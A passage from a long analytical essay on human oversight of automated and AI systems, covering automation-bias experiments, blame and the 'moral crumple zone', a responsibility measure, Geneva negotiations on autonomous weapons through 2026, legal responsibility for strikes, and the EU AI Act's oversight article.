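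How much weight survey evidence deserves depends on an older dispute about responsibility. Oimann and Tollon (2025, *Responsibility gaps and technology*) argue that the two sides of the responsibility-gap debate often talk past each other because they disagree, without saying so, about what is fundamental to responsibility. Some philosophers think that whether a person is responsible is a fact prior to blame, and that blame is right when it matches this fact. If so, a survey is evidence only about people's opinions. Others, following P. F. Strawson, think that being responsible depends on our practices of resentment, gratitude and blame. Attitudes then matter more, because a lasting change in whom people hold responsible for machines could change who is responsible. Even so, the attitudes that matter would be those people keep after learning the facts and hearing the excuses, and an online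 questionnaire about General Smith records only their first reaction.

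## What human overseers achieve and who gets the blame

An overseer may prevent harm or only be present when it happens. Some experiments measure how often people correct an automated system's mistakes, and others test whether people blame an overseer who had little influence over what went wrong.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and to discount information that contradicts it. It causes errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice despite better evidence.

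*Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an early experiment with eighty students. Each student flew eight simulated flights, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for a hundred events that required pressing a button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map never were. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six other times.

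On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it, and obeyed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. But the aid helped them so much with the other 88 events that they finished with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, while students without it finished with 83.7.

The aid therefore improved the students' results, but judging by the same figures, the students hardly improved on the aid. If the aid had pressed the buttons itself, it would have got 88 events right and twelve wrong. The students got between five and six of those twelve right, but they also got about five events wrong that the aid had right. They were steering at the same time, so a person with no other task might have improved on the aid more.

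Small obstacles can discourage people from correcting a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

Training may help people reject wrong advice from AI systems. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they had enough information to see whether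 the advice was right, the estimated chance of switching to a wrong answer from the AI was 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the other participants.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. Neither group switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst, so some of these errors may reflect ordinary deference to advice.

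The paper also reports algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice from a machine, in 45 per cent of trials for the public and 44 per cent for the cadets. These figures are probably too high. They are based on roughly as many trials as there were easy rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include trials in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The size of automation bias also depends on who does the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing something close to their real work found much weaker evidence or none. Time pressure may also increase the bias, but *Stuck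 on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, describes the evidence as inconclusive.

### Recommendations that discriminate

Many employers rely on a human reviewer to catch an AI system's bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people, who read five résumés in each round and picked three candidates to interview. The candidates were all men with similarly good work histories, and their names and club memberships indicated their race. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed the biased ones.

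Participants were up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job if they took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before reading the résumés. Some employers use this kind of test in training.

The bias was easy to miss in this experiment. The candidates were about equally good, so the AI never recommended an obviously bad one, and each participant saw only two rounds with biased recommendations. Someone who compared hundreds of recommendations would be much more likely to notice the pattern. In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, a systemic overseer would do this, not the person who reviews each batch.

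The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied professionals who had been warned about the bias. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers within a time limit and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done many sums or repaid a lot.

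About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" AI, which used both, favouring men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

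Yet the professionals did not follow either system very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and those who had its advice earned no more than those who did not. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

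But the professionals seem to have made both mistakes. They ignored a lot of useful advice, and the little they accepted was enough to reverse the direction of the gender discrimination. The experiment didn't test the generic AI deciding alone, but the AI would presumably have discriminated more than people who followed it only some of the time. So the overseers may have reduced its bias without removing it, and they also lost some of its accuracy.

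Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed thirteen of the participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

In 2022, the American scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people are unable to do what these policies expect of them. He thought the policies therefore create a false sense of security, make faulty algorithms look acceptable, and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm.

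Research on judges gives Green some support. In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) reports that judges commonly overrule algorithmic recommendations in ways that harm defendants. According to a study Walter cites, far fewer people would have gone to prison, with no loss of public safety, if the judges had followed the recommendations.

Later experiments suggest that Green's first claim is too general. West Point cadets rejected most of the wrong advice they received, and experts working on familiar tasks seem less prone to automation bias than online workers. But these differences strengthen the case for his remedy. If performance depends so much on the reviewer, the task and the effort a correction takes, an agency cannot know its reviewers will do well until it tests them.

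The Joint Research Centre drew a similar lesson from its experiment. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) calls for a shift from individual oversight to a system that combines technical measures, training, clear guidelines and continuous monitoring of results.

Better explanations are unlikely to be enough. Walter describes an experiment in which more people identified the bias in an algorithm when given a simple explanation of it. But the generic AI influenced the professionals in Italy and Germany even though they already knew what was wrong with it.

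### Whether accountability makes overseers more careful

An obvious way to make overseers more attentive is to have them explain their decisions. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in an experiment published in 2000. People who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission when using an automated aid than people who were not.

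The effect was weaker among professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in simulated flights with automation failures and found that accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference. The pilots' own attitudes seemed to matter more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and pilots who felt accountable were more likely to verify the automation's output. This does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since a conscientious pilot would probably do both. Pilots also already answer to an airline and a regulator, so an experimenter's questions may add very little.

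Accountability may help most when the machine is unreliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students in a simulated battle tried to identify enemies using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the worse aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

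Accountability can also slow people down. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, forty people managed resources with an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy shared more with the agent but took longer. The delay may not matter in an office, but it could for the shuttle supervisor, who had four seconds to act.

Accountability can give overseers a reason to pay attention, but it can't give them the information or time they need. In the experiments, the students had evidence on their screens that the aid was wrong, whereas the shuttle supervisor had to watch six screens and help a passenger.

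### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human in an automated system may protect the technology and its makers in the same way.

Her idea is often applied to the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car had been driving itself for just under twenty minutes and alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. US federal investigators found that its sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact, but that the software had failed to predict her path. Uber had also disabled the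 manufacturer's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

The operator had been looking at a phone. The investigators named this as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

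This case fits Elish's description only in part. The operator could do nothing in the last 0.2 seconds, but could have watched the road during the previous twenty minutes, and an attentive driver might well have stopped in time. The operator therefore had real control and deserved some blame. But Uber had put one person in a car that usually drove itself, and a person's attention will predictably drift in that situation. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* looks for the causes of automation bias in users, technical design and organisations, but the criminal case penalised only the operator.

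The shuttle supervisor would be a clearer example if, after the collision, the company dismissed the supervisor, announced that it had dealt with the human error, and gave the same six feeds to someone else. The supervisor had much less influence over the collision than the people who designed the job, and did not neglect the job to use a phone.

Experiments suggest that the public may also tend to blame the human. In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, people judged hypothetical crashes in which a driver and an automated car shared control. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. This second case resembles ordinary oversight, in which the machine makes a mistake and the human fails to correct it.

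However, people do not always blame whoever is nearest to the harm. In Kneer and Christen's survey, replacing a pilot with a robot increased the responsibility that participants assigned to the general who had sent it. The survey's scenario had no overseer, and neither experiment measured how much influence a real overseer would have had, so it is hard to say whether an overseer received too much blame.

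### Measuring an overseer's share

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of how much a human contributes to the results of an automated system. It concerns causal responsibility, not blame. The measure is based on how uncertain the outcome remains once we know everything the automation has contributed, so if no uncertainty remains, the human has contributed nothing.

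In the simplest case, a system recommends one of two actions and a human makes the final choice. Let Y be the recommendation and X the human's choice. The human's share is:

Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possibilities, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain to happen has zero. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the human's choice that remains when we know the recommendation, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the two together.

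Suppose the shuttles' software recommends whether to release a stopped shuttle or keep it where it is, and the supervisor decides. Over a hundred stops, the results are:

| | Supervisor releases | Supervisor holds |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends release | 45 | 5 |
| Software recommends holding | 5 | 45 |

1. The software makes each recommendation half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit.
2. The supervisor also makes each choice half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit.
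3. The four combinations have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, so H(X,Y) is about 1.47 bits.
4. The supervisor's share is (1.47 − 1) / 1, or about 47 per cent.

The share is this large, even though the supervisor overrode only ten recommendations in a hundred, because nobody could tell from the recommendations alone which ten those would be. A supervisor who overrode one in a hundred, in an equally balanced way, would have a share of about 8 per cent, and one who always agreed would have none.

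Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who has separate information and uses it perfectly. The operator's share falls below 20 per cent if the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, and is close to zero if it is more than three times as good, even though the operator makes the final decision on every attack. The share rises again if the operator and the machine's designers disagree about which mistakes are worse, because the operator then has good reason to rely less on the machine.

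The model does not include time, so it does not capture Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch, and it can give the same score to an operator who must approve each attack and one who can only veto it. The score is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot show how much an overseer contributed to a particular accident.

### An overseer who overrides at random

The score does not show whether a supervisor's contribution was any good. A supervisor who ignored the software and tossed a coin every time would score 100 per cent. Suppose the software was wrong in exactly ten of the hundred cases, five of each kind. A careful supervisor who corrected all ten errors and a careless one who overrode five recommendations of each kind at random would both produce the table above and score 47 per cent. The first would have made every decision correctly, while the second would probably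 have made things worse.

The formula cannot distinguish between these supervisors because it includes the recommendations and the choices, but not the correct answers. Douer and Meyer's theoretical predictions avoid this problem by assuming that the operator is rational and departs from the machine's advice only for a good reason. That assumption does not hold for everyone whose behaviour we might measure. A high score may show that a supervisor influenced the results, but to decide whether they deserve credit, we also need to compare those results with what the system would have done alone.

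The opposite problem affects good overseers of good systems. A supervisor who thoroughly checks every recommendation, and agrees with them all because they are correct, scores zero. The score is an accurate measure of their effect on those hundred decisions, but it would be a poor reason to say they neglected their duty.

### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

People's behaviour can also differ from the model's predictions. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked sixty students to act as quality inspectors and reject defective rectangles, which tended to be longer than the others. The difference was easy to see for half the students and hard to see for the other half. Each student worked with two systems, one that classified 87 per cent of items correctly and one that classified 69 per cent correctly.

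Douer and Meyer calculated the share that a perfectly rational student would have and measured the students' actual share. They also asked the students to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they had contributed and how far a human using the same system "remains responsible" for the classification.

| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Own contribution | Another person's responsibility |
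|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The three measures broadly rose and fell together. Students contributed less when the system was better, and they noticed this. A second experiment, with thirty students, confirmed that people relied much less on an accurate system if it was set to reject far more items than they would have. Across both experiments, the correlation between the predicted and measured shares was 0.98.

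Even with such a high correlation, measured responsibility can be far from the predicted level. Less accurate students with an accurate system should have had a 12 per cent share of responsibility, but had 46 per cent in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second. Douer and Meyer explain that these students overestimated their own ability and gave the system too little weight. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and obey the system. Much of their measured responsibility therefore came from unhelpful overrides, as it does for the supervisor who overrides at random.

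The last two columns are relevant to the moral crumple zone. Less accurate students who used the accurate system rated their own contribution at only 2.5, but rated the responsibility of another person in the same position at 4.3. Douer and Meyer put the answers on a common scale before comparing them, and conclude that students judged themselves and others alike. That is reasonable as a comparison of patterns, because both ratings fell when the system improved, but the two questions were about different things. The students may have thought that a person can contribute little to a decision and still be responsible for it, which is true of someone with a duty to check. A company that had hired an overseer mainly to take the blame would also want people to think this.

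## Rules for autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts, which any party can attend, has done most of the work. Diplomats call its subject "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

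In 2019, the parties adopted eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions about using weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. A government or an officer therefore cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that the machine chose the target. But the principle does not identify which humans are responsible, or to whom they must answer.

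The reasoning also moves from accountability to responsibility. A machine cannot be accountable because it cannot give a forum its reasons, but it does not follow that some human is to blame for every harm the machine causes, and Sparrow doubted that someone always is. The principle is more convincing if "responsibility" means a duty, because people who decide to use a weapon have duties under the laws of war that they cannot hand over to the weapon.

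### What the 2025 draft asked, and of whom

From 2024, the group worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, deals with human judgement and control in one part and with responsibility and accountability in another. The main provisions are:

| Subject | Who has the duty | What the draft asks |
|---|---|---|
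| Judgement and control | States "should" | Use the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations |
| Judgement and control | States "should" | Ensure that those responsible for using the weapon can anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting its targets, area, duration and number of attacks |
| Judgement and control | States "should" | Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention |
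| Judgement and control | States "should" | Ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself |
| Responsibility and accountability | States "must" | Ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command |
| Responsibility and accountability | States "should" | Provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training |
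| Responsibility and accountability | States "must" | Prevent and suppress violations, and have internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents and act on them |

Almost all of these duties fall on states. An operator would encounter them only through orders, training and the design of the equipment. Under the draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals also remain responsible and accountable "for their decisions" about these weapons. That clearly includes a decision to buy or launch a weapon, but it includes the weapon's mistakes only if someone can trace them to such a decision.

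The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which does not mean that a human must approve each attack. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes a consultation in which the chair asked whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and attacks its targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand. The draft's measures are compatible with sometimes exercising control beforehand. A commander who limits a weapon to attacking warships, for two hours, in an area of sea without civilian traffic has exercised a good deal of control even if nobody watches what happens next. The draft also accepts self-destruction as an alternative to deactivation by a human, so it could permit a weapon that nobody can recall.

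Some of the draft's accountability measures are actually oversight measures. An understandable interface, for example, helps an operator notice that a weapon is about to make a mistake, and is just as useful if nobody later asks the operator for an explanation. The duty to investigate incidents is closer to accountability before a forum, but the forum is internal. The draft gives foreign governments and victims no right to question anyone or see the findings. How well internal investigation works may depend on whether the army's prosecutors are independent and whether its commanders want to hide mistakes.

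Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigners, told the group in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. This is too strong a claim about accountability, since people can account for a launch without controlling what follows. It is more plausible about blame for particular deaths, and anyone who accepts it about blame has a good reason to make the draft's control provisions as strong as its accountability provisions. The control provisions were weaker, since the draft said that states "should" ensure control but "must" ensure accountability.

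### The September 2026 report

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after removing or softening several provisions. The chair had explained some of the changes the day before, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting. He had deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He had also reduced another paragraph to its essentials so that it would not interfere in states' internal matters. This was probably the paragraph on investigating incidents, judging by its place near the end of the text.

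The phrase about control also changed. The December draft had put "human" before both "control" and "judgment", but on the last day Türkiye referred to the report's provisions on "control and human judgment", according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked delegates that day to link "human" to both nouns again. The placement matters because "control" in the engineering sense does not require a person, so a government could argue that a weapon's own guidance system provides the control while a human provides some judgement beforehand. That reading would be strained, since the provision is meant to ensure compliance with laws that bind only states and people, but the earlier wording left less room for it.

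Before joining the consensus, Türkiye said it understood the phrase to create no new legal standard and not to require constant, direct human control at every stage of a weapon's use. It also read "must" as referring only to duties a state already has. These duties differ because some states, including Türkiye, have not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that contains detailed rules on attacks. No other delegation spoke when the chair invited further comments, but their silence so late in the negotiation is weak evidence that they agreed.

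The report also describes what counts as an autonomous weapon. The chair explained that this depends on what a system can do, not what its makers designed it to do. He distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have picked, such as a particular formation, from a category of targets from which the system chooses. A missile that officers send against one column of tanks might therefore fall outside the description, while a missile that looks for any tank in a valley would fall within it. EJIL: Talk!'s legal commentary *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", and the question is fair because the description needed so much explanation on the day it was adopted.

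The provisions on responsibility and accountability survived in some form. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair listed them among the agreed elements when he presented the report to the parties the following week, and called the whole result "monumental". Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also finds that the report falls short of the group's progress, but that it is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

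### Two more years

The convention's Review Conference in November was to decide whether to begin those negotiations. The number of states that had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from 42 in September 2025 to over 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group that wanted a treaty.

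Supporters of a treaty argue that governments did not write the existing laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Some also see accountability gaps in those laws, which place duties on states and individuals but not on machines, as the chair told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint. A treaty could not usefully place duties on machines either, so it would have to close any gap by giving people clearer duties or by creating a forum that can question them.

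Russia told the parties in September that existing laws apply fully to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It expects such weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. It considers human control important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. The United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions, according to the legal news service JURIST. In September the US delegate had been fairly positive about the draft and had asked mainly that it clearly separate existing legal principles from everything else.

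The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wanted negotiations on a binding treaty with stricter rules than the report contains. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The paper also proposes limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These objects stay military, whereas a civilian bus that is a lawful target while it carries troops may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon finds it. The December draft contained a similar restriction, but it was removed before July.

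Both proposals would make oversight less demanding by limiting the situations in which a weapon can make a serious mistake. An overseer would not have to judge from a video feed whether a man is raising his hands to surrender if the weapon could not attack him. The restrictions would not prevent every error, since even a tank may have civilians next to it.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, attributes this to Russian objections, while JURIST attributes it to opposition from both Russia and the United States. The parties instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. They will decide afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

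Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss view has some merit, because the group now has the task of producing an instrument instead of only its elements. But any party can still block the result, and until the parties adopt something binding, armed forces' legal duties come from existing treaties, customary law and their own governments' rules.

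### The American standard

The most influential national rule is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". Some weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

The directive requires judgement, whereas the Geneva texts mention judgement and control. Someone can have one without the other. For example, a commander might study a weapon's test results, the weather and the likely presence of civilians, then launch the weapon with no way for anyone to recall it. The commander has exercised judgement but has no further control. In a 2018 working paper, the US delegation argued that an operator who presses a button by reflex has control but exercises hardly any judgement.

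However, the directive gives the people who apply it much discretion over what counts as "appropriate", and the 2018 paper accepted that the right level varies with the weapon and the circumstances. "Context-appropriate" in the Geneva draft was similarly flexible, though the draft at least listed measures that would help to satisfy it.

*Human Responsibility Retained*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, describes the American standard as more demanding in practice, saying that commanders and operators must remain able to understand a weapon, intervene in its functions and override them when necessary. The US directive does not support such a general requirement, because its definition of an autonomous weapon is not limited to human-supervised ones. The analysis also says that accountability stays with the commanders, operators, designers and officials involved, which is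 better supported. However, neither the directive nor the Geneva texts settle how to divide responsibility among them.

### When a state is responsible

A state can be responsible for what a weapon does even if no individual is to blame. The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules in 2001. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop the conduct, if it is ongoing, and make reparation, for example by paying compensation.

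Attacks with autonomous weapons are straightforward to attribute to a state. Armed forces are organs of the state, and the state is responsible for their conduct even when soldiers exceed their orders. If a unit launches a weapon, the attack is the state's conduct, whether a soldier or software selected the target.

A breach is harder to establish, because the laws of war do not prohibit every civilian death. They prohibit attacks directed at civilians, indiscriminate attacks, and attacks that the attacker expects to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. They also require attackers to take feasible precautions. If a well-tested weapon mistakes a lorry full of farm workers for a missile launcher because of an unforeseeable sensor fault, the attack is attributable to the state, but the state may not have breached any of these rules. A breach would be much more likely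 if the fault had appeared in earlier tests and the armed forces had used the weapon near farms anyway.

State responsibility covers more cases than criminal law does, but not every error. Crootof has proposed relying on it more heavily by creating a category of "war torts", for which states would have to pay even if nobody had committed a war crime.

A state can also be responsible without being accountable to anyone. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. National courts usually grant foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do in war, so the farm workers' families may have a valid complaint that no court can hear.

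### When a commander is responsible

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to deal with their subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, military commanders are liable for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if the crimes resulted from their failure to control those forces properly. Liability also requires that the commander knew or, in the circumstances, should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them, punish them or report them to the authorities. Customary law contains a similar doctrine, though lawyers disagree about how much a commander must have known.

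The doctrine fits human subordinates much better than machines:

| Requirement | Soldiers who shoot prisoners | A weapon that attacks people who are surrendering |
|---|---|---|
| A subordinate's crime | The soldiers intended to kill protected people | The weapon has no criminal intent and is not a legal person |
| Effective control | The commander can give orders to the soldiers and have them punished | The commander may be able to stop the weapon, but cannot punish it |
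| Knowledge | The commander knew or should have known about the crimes | Tests or earlier incidents may have revealed the danger |
| Failure to act | The commander did not prevent, punish or report the crimes | The commander did not recall the weapon, ground it or report the fault |

The last two requirements could be adapted to a weapon fairly easily. A commander who ignores repeated reports that a weapon attacks surrendering soldiers has behaved much like one who ignores repeated reports of a platoon that does the same. The first requirement is the main obstacle, because if the weapon has not committed a crime, the commander had no crime to prevent.

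Effective control here means power over people, specifically to prevent or punish their crimes. A commander can have effective control over a missile crew but no control over the missile once it is in the air. The Geneva provisions on a responsible chain of human command therefore help more when someone in the chain uses a weapon criminally than when everyone in the chain follows the instructions and the weapon still attacks the wrong people.

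An officer who launches an autonomous weapon in order to kill civilians is directly guilty of a war crime, just as if the officer had fired a rifle, so prosecutors do not need the doctrine of command responsibility. Carelessness is harder to prosecute. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and although some courts have accepted recklessness, ordinary negligence is rarely enough. Command responsibility extends to commanders who merely should have known about crimes, but only crimes committed by their subordinates. An officer who is careless with a dangerous machine may therefore avoid an international court, though a court martial could still try the officer for neglecting a duty.

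One response is to extend accountability beyond the existing categories. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* defines accountability much as Bovens does, and proposes "imputed accountability" to identify who ought to answer for acts that the present framework does not cover. A legislature could create such a duty to answer, and it would be fairer to a blameless officer than stretching the criminal law to convict them.

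### The strike on a school in Minab

In the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the school attack on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

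Nobody has shown that an autonomous weapon was involved. Maven helps people choose and process targets, and software that only advises falls outside the definition used here, as the hospital triage system did. Maven would probably also fall outside the description in the Geneva report, which covers systems that can both select and attack targets. A treaty based on that report might therefore not have applied to this strike, even though the strike raises many of the same worries about human judgement.

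Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. If a human approved the strike, that person was in the loop, but other decisions also matter. Someone put the building on a target list or left it there, and someone set the pace of the campaign. The Pentagon has not published findings that identify these people or explain what they knew.

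A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams may have worked at the same time, so the average is not a measure of how long anyone spent on the school, but it makes the question of review more pressing. The laws of war require attackers to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military. If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, that check either was not done or failed. It is not publicly known whether anyone compared the target with recent images or whether a lawyer reviewed it. The reported warnings may matter most, because an officer who never learned that the building was a school might have an excuse, while one who ignored a warning would have a much weaker one.

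The AI's part in the strike makes little difference to state responsibility. If US forces carried out the attack, it is attributable to the United States, and the remaining legal question is whether they breached their duties, including the duty to take feasible precautions. Command responsibility would be harder to establish because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and people who sincerely believed they were attacking a military building did not intend to attack children. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. The public could still blame a commander who had ignored a warning or demanded more targets than anyone could check.

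Little of what is publicly known amounts to an account given to a forum. Unnamed officials have spoken to journalists, who cannot compel anyone to answer. Palantir and Anthropic have made public statements about their own products, but not about the decision to attack. The Pentagon's investigation could hold officers to account within the military even if its findings stay secret, and a closed briefing could let Congress hold the Pentagon to account. But in neither case could the children's families question the officers or judge their reasons.

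## Rules for civilian systems

Unlike the families in Minab, someone harmed by a civilian system can usually turn to a regulator, which examines whether a company met its duties, and to a court, which may have to decide who pays. The European Union has separate laws for these two questions, whereas Britain has put most of its rules on both for driverless vehicles into one statute.

### Oversight in the EU AI Act

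The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that keeps certain regulated products safe, such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I), and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III). The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. If a supermarket chain buys a program that ranks job applicants and rejects the lowest-ranked without human review, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

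Article 14 is mainly about what the provider has to build. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the program, specify measures for the chain to carry out, or both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the chain's overseers must be able to:

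- understand what the program can and cannot do, and notice when something goes wrong
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on its output
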